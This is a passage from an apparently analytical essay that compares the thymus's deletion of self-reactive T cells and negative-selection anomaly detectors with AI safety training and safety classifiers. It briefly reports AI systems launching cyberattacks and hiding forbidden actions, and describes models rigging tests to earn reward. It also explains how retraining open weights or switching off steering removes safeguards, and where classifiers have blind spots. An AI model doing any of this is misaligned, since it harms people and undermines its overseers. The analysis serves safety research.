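The immunology in the essay is much weaker. The author treats the thymus as a place where T cells learn to recognise and respond to threats, and concludes that immune systems become safer through recognition rather than suppression. But T cells in the thymus encounter the body's own peptides, and the T cells that bind them too strongly usually die. In *Elimination of Self-Reactive T Cells in the Thymus*, Dzhagalov, Chen and colleagues (2013) followed these deaths under a microscope in slices of thymus and found that other cells engulfed the dying T cells almost at once. The author briefly acknowledges this elimination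 but does not account for it in the argument.

The author also compares safety training to immunosuppression, which leaves patients vulnerable to infection. That comparison fails because immunosuppressive drugs weaken useful immune responses along with harmful ones, while refusal training targets only the model's harmful responses, even if it sometimes suppresses harmless ones too. Vaccination would have been a better comparison, since many vaccines combine a harmless part of a pathogen with an ingredient that provokes an immune response.

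A poor analogy does not make the proposal wrong. Some evidence supports the premise that training can leave harmful material in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models benefit from learning to recognise harmful patterns as they learn them. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method, close to the essay's proposal, that labels training text as toxic or non-toxic. It reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on Toxigen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Training on unlabelled 4chan text, combined with weak steering, reduced toxicity more on both.

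Kutasov and colleagues provide some indirect support. In one of their examples from after the advice training, the model considers blackmail, explains why it would be wrong and rejects it. They also report a larger improvement when they trained a model on good responses to prompts that included an instruction to be ruthless. But many of the stories that reduced blackmail involved no such temptation, so a model can apparently improve without rehearsing the harmful pattern.

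### How far the teaching carries over

Good behaviour that a model learns in one setting may not appear in another. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but the update still lists recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems launched cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

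This suggests that generalising to one audit is a modest achievement, but it does not contradict the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who tested a limited set of situations and warn that a model could still cause harm in others. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so an ethical explanation in a model's answer is weaker evidence of what produced its behaviour.

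Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, offer more encouraging evidence. They had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

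The agents trained against several benchmarks at once, which may be why their methods carried over better than training on one kind of scenario. Variety also helped when Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their safety training but left the users' requests unchanged. The model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though it never needed the tools. But the agents' methods apply to failures that researchers can already measure, which excludes any that nobody has noticed.

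### Failures that teaching does not address

Teaching good behaviour is most useful when developers cannot list every bad action in advance, such as when an agent faces an unfamiliar conflict between its task and someone's interests. It also helps with requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, where a partial answer may be better than a refusal or full instructions. It may reduce over-refusal as well.

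Teaching good behaviour does not correct a bad incentive elsewhere in training. If training rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model may learn to rig the tests instead of writing a working program. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent this, and say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

Teaching also offers little protection against someone who can retrain the model. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that gives excellent ethical advice but also contains information on how to make a virus more infectious. A user can train it on examples of obedient answers until it provides that information. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which even retraining with no harmful purpose undid much of a model's safety training.

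Steering is even easier to undo, because a user who runs the model can leave it off. Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan data would produce more toxic text than the model trained on clean data. To protect against such a user, a developer has to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, which is the aim of unlearning and data filtering.

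## What deletion leaves undetectable

The negative selection algorithm can keep every detector that is safe to keep and still miss some attacks. A string is a hole if it lies outside self but every detector that matches it also matches something in self. Deletion removes all of those detectors, so none is left to detect the string. An ordinary gap, by contrast, exists only when a computer has stored just some of the possible detectors.

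D’haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, explain why the difference between ordinary gaps and holes matters when several computers protect the same data. If four computers generate their detectors independently and each misses half of all possible changes through ordinary gaps, about 6% of changes escape all four. A hole escapes all four because each computer has deleted the detectors that would have caught it.

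### Two holes among eight strings

Three-bit strings are long enough to show how a hole forms. This example uses the 1994 algorithm's rule, *r*-contiguous matching, in which two strings match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent positions. With *r* set to 2, the string 110 matches 111 because both begin with 11. It does not match 011 because the two agree only in the middle position.

Suppose self consists of 110 and 011. All eight three-bit strings are candidate detectors. Three of them (110, 111 and 010) match the first self string, and three (011, 111 and 010) match the second. The program deletes these four strings and keeps 000, 001, 100 and 101.

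| Nonself string | Detectors that match it | Survivors among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 001, 100 | all three | detectable |
| 001 | 000, 001, 101 | all three | detectable |
| 100 | 000, 100, 101 | all three | detectable |
| 101 | 001, 100, 101 | all three | detectable |
| 010 | 010, 011, 110 | none | hole |
| 111 | 011, 110, 111 | none | hole |

Each hole combines parts of the two self strings. The string 111 has the first two bits of 110 and the last two of 011, while 010 has the first two bits of 011 and the last two of 110. A detector matches a string if they agree on at least two adjacent bits, and every adjacent pair in these holes also occurs in the same position in a self string.

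Longer strings have holes for the same reason. If two self strings agree in *r* − 1 adjacent positions, joining the start of one to the end of the other at the shared part can produce a hole. Any stretch of *r* bits in the combined string is too short to extend past both ends of the shared part, so it also appears at the same position in one of the two self strings.

### Why other matching rules also have holes

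D’haeseleer and colleagues prove that holes can exist under any practical rule in which every detector matches the same number of strings and every string matches the same number of detectors. The proof works by building one:

1. Choose any string to hide, and list all the detectors that match it.
2. For each detector on the list, find another string that it matches, and add that string to self.
3. Run the deletion step. Every detector on the list now matches something in self, so the program deletes them all and the chosen string becomes a hole.

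A nonself string becomes an undetectable "hole" when every detector that matches it also matches a self string and is therefore deleted. This takes at most as many self strings as there are detectors matching the nonself string. With 32-bit strings and *r* set to 8, that maximum is about 5% of all possible strings, but under *r*-contiguous matching two self strings are often enough. The proof shows that holes are possible, and how many a real file produces depends on its contents. Exact matching produces none, because each detector matches only the string identical to it and can be deleted without exposing any other.

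D’haeseleer and colleagues also counted the holes for a randomly generated file of 1,000 bytes, which they split into 250 strings of 32 bits.

| *r* | Strings that each detector matches | Holes | Holes as a share of all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56% | 2,649 | 0.00006% |
| 10 | 1.17% | 24,911 | 0.0006% |
| 9 | 2.44% | 2,150,714 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 5.08% | about 518 million | 12% |

The holes multiply quickly as matching becomes looser. With *r* set to 8, no number of detectors could catch 90% of random changes to this file.

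Real changes are rarely random, and holes tend to lie close to self. Such holes can be useful in a system that monitors how a program behaves, because small departures from normal are often harmless and a hole prevents a false alarm. But they are a serious weakness in a virus detector, because a virus consists of machine code, like the program it infects, and is therefore more likely than a random string to fall into a hole. D'haeseleer and colleagues therefore advise developers to estimate the miss rate from the changes they expect, when those are known.

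### Changing the representation

Different matching rules have different holes, so one remedy is to use several. Detectors with a low *r* can cover most of the strings while detectors with a high *r* fill the holes between them. Another remedy is for each computer to represent the data differently, for example by rearranging the bits before it looks for matches.

In the three-bit example, suppose a second computer swaps the last two bits of every string. Self becomes 101 and 011, and only detectors 000 and 110 survive. The swap leaves the old hole 111 unchanged, and detector 110 now matches it. It changes the other hole, 010, to 001, which detector 000 matches. These two detectors match all six nonself strings, so the second computer has no holes.

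Rearranging bits does not always remove a hole. If self also contains 101, its three strings are all the possible arrangements of two ones and a zero. Any rearrangement produces the same three strings, so 111 remains a hole. Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, shows that rearrangement makes holes rarer, because more self strings are needed to create one, but cannot always prevent them.

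A more thorough method replaces every possible string with a different, randomly chosen one. Hofmeyr's system represented each network connection it monitored as a 49-bit string, so a full replacement table would have needed more than 500 trillion entries. He considered two versions that need less storage. The first uses a formula with two stored numbers, but it can give a self string and a nonself string the same code, which creates new holes. The second cuts each string into eight-bit pieces and looks up a replacement for each piece in a table of 256 entries. It never adds holes, but it takes more storage than the formula.

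Spreading self strings apart also makes random candidates match self more often, so the program has to generate more of them. The system may also raise more false alarms if its training data are incomplete. Hofmeyr points out that self strings missing from the training data may lie near those included, and so fall into holes where no detector reacts to them.

Hofmeyr suggests that the differences between people's MHC molecules may give the immune system its own set of representations.

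### Holes close to self in the T cell repertoire

*Degenerate T-cell Recognition of Peptides on MHC Molecules Creates Large Holes* estimates that T cells miss about a third of foreign peptides, based on a comparison of human peptides with those of 174 bacterial species and 1,000 viruses. Only 0.2% of the foreign peptides that MHC molecules would display were identical to a displayed self-peptide, so nearly all of the predicted holes come from cross-reactivity. The holes are predicted from the peptides' similarity, and they are real only if the body silences or removes every T cell that could respond.

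George, Kessler and Levine (2017) reached a more encouraging result in *Effects of thymic selection on T cell recognition*. They modelled binding strengths as random and asked how strict deletion should be. T cells that bind easily recognise viruses well but are likely to die in the thymus, while T cells that bind almost nothing survive but are useless.

A simplified calculation shows why there is a best point in between. Suppose a T cell meets 10,000 self-peptides and has the same small chance *p* of binding any peptide, whether self or foreign. Its chance of surviving and also recognising a particular foreign peptide is:

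p × (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

This is highest when *p* is about one in 10,000. About 37% of T cells then survive deletion, which is within the 20 to 50% range that Yates reports for real T cells. George and colleagues likewise found in their fuller model that deletion at realistic survival rates leaves nearly the greatest possible number of T cells that can recognise something foreign.

The simplified calculation treats foreign peptides as unrelated to self. Mutated proteins in tumours are a harder case because they often differ from a self-peptide by a single amino acid. Sodi and colleagues note that the same is true of many pathogen peptides that T cells recognise.

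*Contact map dependence of a T cell receptor binding repertoire* (Ng Chau, George and colleagues, 2021) simulated this case. The simulation calculated how strongly a receptor binds a peptide by adding up the interactions between the amino acids that touch, which were identified from the crystal structure of a mouse receptor. Seven positions on the peptide touched the modelled receptor chain, each touching between one and five of the receptor's amino acids.

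Ng Chau and colleagues deleted every receptor that bound any of 10,000 self-peptides too strongly, then changed one amino acid in a self-peptide. The surviving receptors recognised the altered peptide more often if the change was at a position with five contacts than at one with a single contact. Two peptides that are each one amino acid away from self can therefore differ in how well T cells detect them. Deleting against a larger set of self-peptides also made the survivors less likely to recognise altered ones, even when the same share of receptors survived. The researchers assigned the interaction strengths at random, so their results are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

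Evidence from real T cells also suggests that deletion affects the detection of peptides that closely resemble self. *Analysis of thymic generation of shared T‐cell receptor α repertoire* (2023) compared receptors associated with mutated tumour peptides with those associated with the normal versions. The thymus generated both groups at equal frequencies, and they were still similar among T cells that had left it, although both differed from receptors associated with HIV. Deletion seems to have affected receptors for the mutated peptides much as it affected receptors for the normal ones.

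Yet doctors find that mutated peptides are easier targets for cancer treatment than normal ones. The study suggests peripheral tolerance may account for the difference. If so, some apparent holes contain T cells that other mechanisms restrain, and treatment might release those cells. But the study examined only one of the T cell receptor's two chains, so it could have missed differences between complete receptors.

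Loose binding makes the problem worse. Wortel and colleagues reran their simulation of human and HIV peptides with receptors that needed to match only three adjacent amino acids instead of four. The surviving receptors were worse at telling HIV from self. When the simulation deleted every receptor that matched any of a large sample of self-peptides, so few survived that they could no longer tell HIV from self at all.

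### Blind spots far from self

Some blind spots seem to come from positive selection. In *Self-mediated positive selection of T cells sets an obstacle*, Koncz, Balogh and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a young T cell survives only if it can bind a self-peptide, so the thymus should produce few T cells that recognize peptides that look nothing like self.

Researchers looked at the five amino acids in a displayed peptide that touch the T cell receptor. They used two sets of foreign peptides already tested on T cells, one of 3,380 and one of 635. In both sets, this five-amino-acid sequence was more likely to be rare or absent in human proteins if the peptide had provoked no response.

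This might only mean that unusual peptides are hard for any T cell to bind, but another result makes the thymus a likelier explanation. Cells in the outer thymus, where positive selection takes place, cut up proteins with an enzyme complex that other cells lack. Sequences that this complex was unlikely to produce were less likely to provoke a response. The same was not true of sequences that a similar complex, used elsewhere in the body, was unlikely to produce.

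Koncz and colleagues then looked for the missing T cells directly, using published data on 22 healthy people and 296 peptides from the virus that causes COVID-19. People were less likely to have T cells for peptides with rare sequences. They were also less likely to have T cells for sequences from genes that are very active in the outer thymus, as deletion would predict.

T cells therefore seem to respond best to peptides that are neither very similar to self nor very different from it. Deleting fewer T cells would help only with peptides similar to self. The cells that could recognise very different peptides would still be missing, because they died of neglect.

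### Why it is hard to find a hole

To prove that deletion has created a hole, researchers would have to show that an animal once had T cells for a peptide and that the thymus killed all of them. Sodi and colleagues explain that this is difficult partly because a mouse has only a few hundred T cells for most peptides. Also, if a mouse does not respond to a peptide, the matching cells may still be present but anergic, or regulatory T cells may be suppressing them.

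Searching for missing receptors is even harder. Most receptors occur in only one individual, so if a person lacks a receptor, the random process that makes receptors probably never produced it in that person. Researchers can compare T cells from before and after selection in the same mouse, but not in the same person.

Sodi and colleagues conclude that there is little direct evidence that the thymus removes every T cell for a particular peptide. In men, about a third of the T cells for a male peptide escaped deletion, which also suggests that complete holes are uncommon. Immunologists have also proposed that holes explain weaker immunity in old age, since the repertoire becomes less diverse. But many different receptors contribute to each response, and ageing also changes how T cells move and use energy.

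### Fixed holes and scattered holes

If the thymus tested every T cell on every self-peptide, people with the same MHC variants and self-peptides would lack the same T cells throughout their lives. A virus that evolved peptides that only the missing T cells would have recognized could avoid T cells in one person after another.

Because each T cell meets different self-peptides, deletion on a sample scatters the holes, which can help detection. In the three-bit example, suppose the program has 100 copies of each of the eight detectors and tests each copy on only one of the two self strings, chosen at random. Detectors 111 and 010 match both strings, so the program deletes all their copies. Detectors 110 and 011 each match only one, so about half of their copies survive.

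| Strings | Matching copies before deletion | After testing on all of self | After testing on one self string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self (110 and 011) | 300 each | 0 | about 50 each |
| Former holes (111 and 010) | 300 each | 0 | about 100 each |
| The other four nonself strings | 300 each | 300 each | 300 each |

After complete deletion, the system responds to the holes exactly as it responds to self, but after partial deletion it responds weakly to self and about twice as strongly to the former holes. If the system raised an alarm only when at least 75 copies matched, it would report all six nonself strings and ignore both self strings. Butler and colleagues proposed the same principle, quorum sensing, for T cells. The threshold separates self from nonself so cleanly here only because every string starts with the same number of matching detectors.

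Sodi and colleagues report an estimate that each human T cell tests only 1 to 5% of self-peptides. If that is right, researchers should not expect the same receptors to be missing from every repertoire. Their failure to find clear holes is therefore consistent with deletion that removes different receptors from different repertoires, but methods too weak to detect holes would give the same result.

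Scattering probably gives less protection near the most common self-peptides, because nearly all the T cells that bind them die in the thymus. A virus that imitates one of these peptides could still exploit nearly the same hole in many people's T cell repertoires.

### Which AI failures more examples can fix

If safeguards correspond to the repertoire, a hole is a harmful request that a safeguard cannot distinguish from a harmless one using the information it reads. Developers can close a gap in the training data by adding the missing examples, but they cannot close a hole by adding safeguards that read the same information.

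If a classifier's training data left out a language, adding examples in that language should help. But if the classifier reads one message at a time, no number of examples can help it distinguish a toxicologist's question from a poisoner's when the words are identical. Developers would have to give it more information, such as the rest of the conversation, or have it judge the answer instead of the question.

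The distinction is less clear for AI than for bit strings. The *r*-contiguous rule never changes, but a neural network learns which features of a request to use, so new examples can also change its representation. Developers can be sure they have found a hole only if the safeguard's input lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Recent studies provide evidence of both kinds of failure, though none was designed to separate them. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that Claude's misbehaviour as an agent fell faster once its safety training included more varied examples, which suggests a gap in training.

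Weng and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a hole when only a user's own limits separated legitimate requests from harmful ones. Defences that did not learn those limits either let through nearly all attacks or blocked nearly all legitimate work. This is to be expected when a safeguard lacks the information it needs, because making it stricter only replaces missed attacks with blocked legitimate work.

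The safe-completion results from Yuan and colleagues (2025) also suggest a problem with representation. Judging the answer instead of the request improved safety most when the user's intent was unclear, which is when the right response is hardest to determine from the request alone. However, the new method also rewarded helpfulness, so that change may not explain the whole improvement.

Developers could test whether a safeguard misses harmful requests because of a gap in its training examples or because it needs different information. They could collect harmful requests that it misses and harmless requests that closely resemble them, then add half of each group to its training. If the safeguard then catches more of the remaining harmful requests without blocking more of the harmless ones, the cause was probably a gap in the examples. If every improvement comes with a similar rise in false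 alarms, the safeguard probably needs different information.

A second safeguard may not use a different representation from the first, and Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any two of their seven safeguards failed on different requests. Hofmeyr's approach would be to choose the second safeguard by its input, for example by pairing a classifier that checks single messages with one that checks everything an agent has done so far. The second classifier would cost more to run, and developers would have to test it separately for false alarms.

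## Whether deletion scales to large and varied inputs

As the protected data grow, almost every random candidate detector matches something in self, and the negative selection algorithm has to discard it. Generating enough detectors can therefore take too long well before holes become the main problem. Forrest and colleagues calculated the computation required in 1994 and considered it the method's major limitation.

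### The cost of finding a detector

Let *p* be the chance that a random detector matches a random string, *N* the number of self strings, and *f* the share of changes that the user is willing to miss. One detector misses a random changed string with probability 1 − *p*, so *R* independent detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴿ. Setting this equal to *f* and solving for *R* gives, for small *p*:

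detectors needed ≈ −ln(f) / p

The size of self does not appear in this formula, so in theory the same few detectors could protect any amount of data. But each detector must first survive deletion, which means failing to match all *N* self strings. A random candidate does so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the program has to generate enough candidates to make up for the rest:

candidates needed ≈ −ln(f) / (p(1 − p)ᴺ)

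With 32-bit strings and *r* set to 8, *p* is about 0.051. Catching at least 90% of random changes then takes about 45 detectors, but the number of candidates needed to produce them depends heavily on the amount of data to protect.

| Self strings | Size of the data | Candidates that survive | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 bytes | 1 in 14 | 610 |
| 100 | 400 bytes | 1 in 180 | 8,300 |
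| 200 | 800 bytes | 1 in 34,000 | 1.5 million |
| 400 | 1,600 bytes | 1 in 1.1 billion | 51 billion |

Stricter matching reduces the number of candidates needed but requires more detectors. If *r* is 11 instead of 8, protecting 200 strings takes about 1,260 candidates and 410 detectors. Forrest and colleagues show that the number of candidates is lowest when *p* is about 1/*N*. Detectors and candidates then both grow in proportion to the data, at roughly 2.3 detectors and 6.3 candidates for every self string. Since the program then stores more detectors than there are self strings, a plain list of the self strings would be shorter, and it would catch every change.

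The formulas assume that the self strings are random and independent of one another, that the changed string is random, and that detectors succeed or fail independently. Forrest and colleagues first tested the formulas on data that met the first two assumptions. They needed an average of 34,915 candidate detectors to protect 128 random strings, close to the predicted 33,561. The 46 detectors that they kept caught 84.3% of changes instead of the predicted 90.6%, probably because the detectors are concentrated in the parts of the space outside self and so overlap.

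Protecting real programs took far fewer candidates than the formula predicts. For a DOS program made up of 655 strings, with *r* set to 9, finding ten detectors took an average of 7,274 candidates, compared with roughly 100 million under the formula. Program code is repetitive, so many self strings eliminate the same candidates. Those ten detectors caught a virus in all 100 trials, partly because the virus altered about 76 strings, which gave them many chances to match.

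### A test on network traffic

Results on network traffic differed from the formula in the opposite direction. In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley (2001) tried to detect intrusions in 15 to 20 minutes of recorded traffic. They described each connection by 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets, and a detector matched a connection if the two agreed on *r* neighbouring fields. They chose a type of traffic with only 192 normal connections. They used 154 of these to delete detectors and kept the other 38 for testing.

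With *r* set to 4, the formula predicted that 955 candidates would produce enough detectors to catch 80% of random changes. The program ran for a day without finding any valid detectors. A likely reason is that many fields in real traffic take only a few common values, so a random candidate matches some normal connection far more often than the formula predicts.

Kim and Bentley then raised *r* to 9, which let the program find a detector every 72 seconds, or 1,000 in about 20 hours. The table shows how much of each kind of test data the detectors flagged, averaged over five runs.

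| Test data | 100 detectors | 1,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated intrusions | 9–11% | 14–16% |
| Random strings | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Normal connections | 7.9% | 12.6% |

The detectors flagged intrusions only slightly more often than normal connections, and adding detectors increased both rates. The test included only 38 normal connections, so even this small difference is uncertain.

Kim and Bentley blamed the shortage of detectors. They calculated that catching 80% of intrusions would take about 644 million detectors and 1,429 years on their computer, but their formula gives about 71 million detectors, or some 160 years. A modern computer would be much faster, but the rise in false alarms suggests that more detectors would not have been enough. Kim and Bentley also suspected the matching rule, because intrusions often show up as a combination of events, which a rule that compares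 neighbouring fields can easily miss.

They concluded that negative selection should filter out bad detectors rather than produce good ones. In a follow-up, *The Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection*, they bred new detectors from those that best matched known intrusions, and used negative selection only to discard offspring that matched normal traffic. They reported good detection with very few false alarms. But unlike the 1994 algorithm, this method needs labelled examples of intrusions.

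### Spreading detectors over many computers

Hofmeyr reported much better results on network traffic two years before Kim and Bentley's test. His system detected real intrusions on a local network with less than one false alarm a day, and it used at most five kilobytes of memory on each computer.

Hofmeyr argues that negative detection scales well because the computers do not have to communicate. Suppose ten computers each store a tenth of a list of normal connections. If one of them detects a connection that is not in its part, it has to query the other nine before it can raise an alarm. A computer that uses negative detectors does not have to query the others, because a match is itself evidence of an intrusion. Adding computers therefore increases coverage without requiring more messages, and if one computer fails, the rest keep working. Hofmeyr shows that any scalable system that relies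 on communication is less robust.

This argument is about the number of computers, but the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the size of self. In the 32-bit example with 200 self strings, ten computers could share the work by holding about five detectors each. Finding each detector would still take about 34,000 candidates, because a detector must not match any self string, whichever computer it runs on.

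Hofmeyr also changed how the system represented connections. According to Kim and Bentley, this change and a refined theory cut the number of candidates by a factor of up to a thousand on data with regular patterns. But in the 32-bit example, about 130 more self strings would cancel that reduction.

Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, argues that Hofmeyr's system worked because its version of self was unrealistically small. Its 49-bit strings recorded only which two computers had connected and what type of service they used. The 2.3 million connections in fifty days of traffic produced only 3,900 distinct strings. An attack inside an ordinary connection, such as a malicious command to a mail server, would look normal in this format.

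Stibor then considers a network of 254 computers that connect to 254 outside servers offering 500 services. This network could produce about 32 million distinct strings. With *r* at 12, the value Hofmeyr's system used, finding one detector would take about 10⁶⁶⁷⁸¹ random candidates. This calculation treats the strings as random and independent, so real traffic might require far fewer candidates. Raising *r* to 28 would reduce the number of candidates to a few hundred million, but the system would then need more than 50 million detectors to catch 90% of random changes, too many to fit in five kilobytes.

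### Why detectors cannot fill a space with many dimensions

Bit strings represent some data poorly, so other researchers built a version of negative selection for measurements. Each item is a point with one coordinate per measurement, and each detector is a ball that contains no self points. A new point that falls inside a ball counts as nonself.

This works on a flat surface, where a few large discs can cover most of the empty space. As the number of dimensions grows, a ball fills a rapidly shrinking share of the box that encloses it.

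| Dimensions | Share of the box that the largest possible ball fills | Minimum number of such balls needed to fill a box's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.25% | about 400 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | about 40 million |

Real detectors would need to be smaller than this to avoid self, and they would also overlap and leave gaps.

Stibor compared ball-shaped detectors with two statistical methods that learn from normal examples alone. A Parzen window places a small bump of probability on every normal example, adds the bumps together and flags points where the total is low. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the normal examples. Neither method has to fill the fast-growing space outside self.

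Stibor found that negative selection could not compete with these methods on data with many dimensions. With few dimensions, it did about as well as a simpler alternative that recognises self directly, so generating detectors brought no clear benefit there either. The statistical methods also have drawbacks. A Parzen window, for example, compares each new point with every training example, which makes it impractical for very large datasets.

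### Finding the survivors without generating them

For bit strings, the exponential running time turned out to be avoidable. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* had already introduced two algorithms whose running time grows in proportion to the data. Stibor points out that their running time still grows exponentially with *r*, so setting *r* to 64 would take at least 2⁶⁴ steps, or about 18 quintillion. Stibor suspected that generating every valid detector always requires time exponential in *r*, but acknowledged having no proof.

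A program can avoid the problem by never listing the detectors. Elberfeld and Textor, in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, showed how to build a compressed representation of all the surviving detectors in polynomial time, so the cost no longer grows exponentially with the data or *r*.

The idea is easiest to see with *r*-chunk detectors, which specify *r* adjacent bits at one position and ignore the rest of the string. Take the earlier example in which self consists of 110 and 011 and *r* is 2. The self strings begin with 11 or 01 and end with 10 or 11. Deletion removes the detectors for exactly these four pieces and leaves all the others. To classify a new string, the program only has to check whether it contains a piece that is missing from self:

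- 100 begins with 10, which no self string does, so the program reports it.
- 111 begins with 11 and ends with 11. Both pieces occur in self, so the program accepts it.
- 010 begins with 01 and ends with 10. The program accepts it for the same reason.

The program generates no detectors, but it gives the same answers as a complete set would, so it misses the same two holes, 111 and 010.

The *r*-contiguous detectors of the 1994 algorithm are harder to handle because each one spans the whole string. In *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (2011), Elberfeld and Textor solve this by building an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. For *N* self strings of length *ℓ*, its running time grows as follows:

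training time ∝ N × ℓ × r × number of symbols in the alphabet

classification time ∝ ℓ

With 200 self strings of 32 bits and *r* set to 8, the training product is about 100,000. Doubling the number of self strings doubles the product to about 200,000, but it would increase the number of candidates needed for random generation from 1.5 million to 51 billion.

Not every kind of detector allows such a shortcut. To classify a new item, a program must determine whether any possible detector matches it without matching self, and for some matching rules that may be hard. Liśkiewicz and Textor prove in *Negative selection algorithms without generating detectors* that a program can efficiently simulate the full set of string detectors if and only if it can efficiently answer an associated yes-or-no question of this kind.

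A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. In *Negative Selection Algorithms*, Textor describes a version that counts how many surviving detectors match each string. This gives a score instead of a yes or no, so users can choose how high a score should trigger an alarm. Textor warns that this version may be too slow for large files and alphabets, and offers another score that is faster to compute and often works about as well.

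These algorithms remove one of the main objections to negative selection. *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) recounts that performance problems had led many researchers to dismiss the method before the faster versions existed. But the faster versions give the same answers as the slower ones, so they also make the same mistakes. D'haeseleer and colleagues found many holes when matching was loose, and the automaton would miss all of them.

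Speed also does not improve a matching rule that ignores what the data mean. Stibor demonstrated this with points on a square, encoding each point's horizontal and vertical positions in eight bits each. Self was a sample of 1,000 points from one region. Ideally, the holes would fall in and around that region, so that the system accepted normal points it had not seen.

When *r* was less than 8, a detector could not span one complete coordinate, and any holes appeared in the wrong places. The best results came when *r* was 10. When *r* was above 11, detectors covered much of the normal region and would have raised false alarms there.

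Stibor then randomly rearranged the bits, as Hofmeyr had proposed for reducing holes. In 50 trials on each of two datasets, the holes scattered across the square instead of staying near self. Rearranging bits can therefore expose a particular hole while making the detectors worse at identifying what is normal.

### Detectors written by a language model

*Immuno-VLM* (Fang, Fang and Ji, 2026) returns to negative selection with a different source of detectors. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as directions in the same space, so a photograph of a dog points in nearly the same direction as the word "dog". CLIP tends to assign unfamiliar images to familiar categories, and may label a robotic dog as a golden retriever.

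Random detectors are almost useless in this space because it has at least 512 dimensions. Fang and colleagues measure similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For a random direction in *d* dimensions, they give this limit:

chance of a similarity of at least ε, positive or negative ≤ 2e^(−dε²/2)

In 512 dimensions, a random detector has less than a one in five billion chance of reaching a similarity of 0.3 with a given category. Nearly all random detectors are therefore too far from any category to help define its edge.

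Fang and colleagues instead ask a language model to describe things that someone could mistake for each category. For "wolf", it might suggest a husky or an Alaskan malamute. It also describes familiar objects in strange settings, such as a car melting in lava. A filter keeps descriptions whose similarity to the category is between 0.3 and 0.7, which removes synonyms and irrelevant suggestions. The researchers then train a small add-on to CLIP that moves images closer to their own category and away from these descriptions. About 100 descriptions per category worked best.

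The system was tested on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the known categories that are chosen to fool image classifiers. Guessing gives a detection score of 50, and perfectly separating known from unknown images gives 100.

| Source of the negative examples | Detection score | Accuracy on known categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP alone) | 66.8 | 78.2% |
| Random noise | 68.2 | 78.0% |
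| Random dictionary words | 72.5 | 77.8% |
| Language model, unfiltered | 79.8 | 77.6% |
| Language model, with the filter and a separate threshold for each category | 83.4 | 78.5% |

Even the full system is far from reliable. When set to accept 95% of known images, it accepted 28.5% of unknown ones, compared with 61.3% for a standard method using CLIP alone.

The evidence on the filter is inconsistent. Fang and colleagues report that removing its upper limit cut accuracy on known categories by 12%, because the language model had generated synonyms such as "missile" for "projectile". Yet accuracy in the unfiltered test fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Training a system to reject a synonym teaches it to reject self, so the danger is real in principle, but its size is unclear.

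The method is also less general than the 1994 algorithm, which assumed nothing about what an attack would look like. Fang and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that the descriptions cover the whole edge of each category. The guarantee does not apply to any kind of lookalike that the language model fails to describe.

### Cost and similarity in AI safeguards

Unlike the 1994 algorithm, refusal training and safety classifiers do not require exponentially growing amounts of computation. They learn a boundary between requests to answer and requests to block, and training on twice as many examples takes about twice as long. Training on more examples does not make the finished classifier slower to check a request. The add-on in Immuno-VLM took 3.5 hours of processor time to train and adds 0.04 milliseconds to the 12.5 that CLIP needs for each image.

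The failures on network traffic are therefore no reason to think that these safeguards will become impractical as their inputs grow, but they don't prove that the safeguards will scale well either. Developers may need many examples even if each one requires few resources, and to learn a boundary from both sides they need harmful examples as well as harmless ones. The thymus limits its work by testing each T cell on only a sample of self-peptides, but it too depends on similar peptides having similar consequences.

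That dependence on similarity does carry over to AI. Every safeguard has to treat new requests like the old ones they resemble, and this helps only if requests it represents as similar are also similar in the harm they could do. Shared words are a poor guide to harm, since a question about treating pesticide poisoning can use nearly the same words as one about causing it, and a harmful request may share no words with its translation into another language.

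A neural network can learn a better measure of similarity, but efficient training can still teach it the wrong one if the examples are poorly chosen. In the Immuno-VLM tests, random noise barely helped, and most of the improvement came from negative examples close in meaning to the known categories.

Finding such examples is probably harder for safety than for images. People generally agree that a husky is not a wolf, so a language model can list lookalikes with some confidence. But a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question, so no list of lookalikes can separate them.

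## Whether safeguards attack harmless requests

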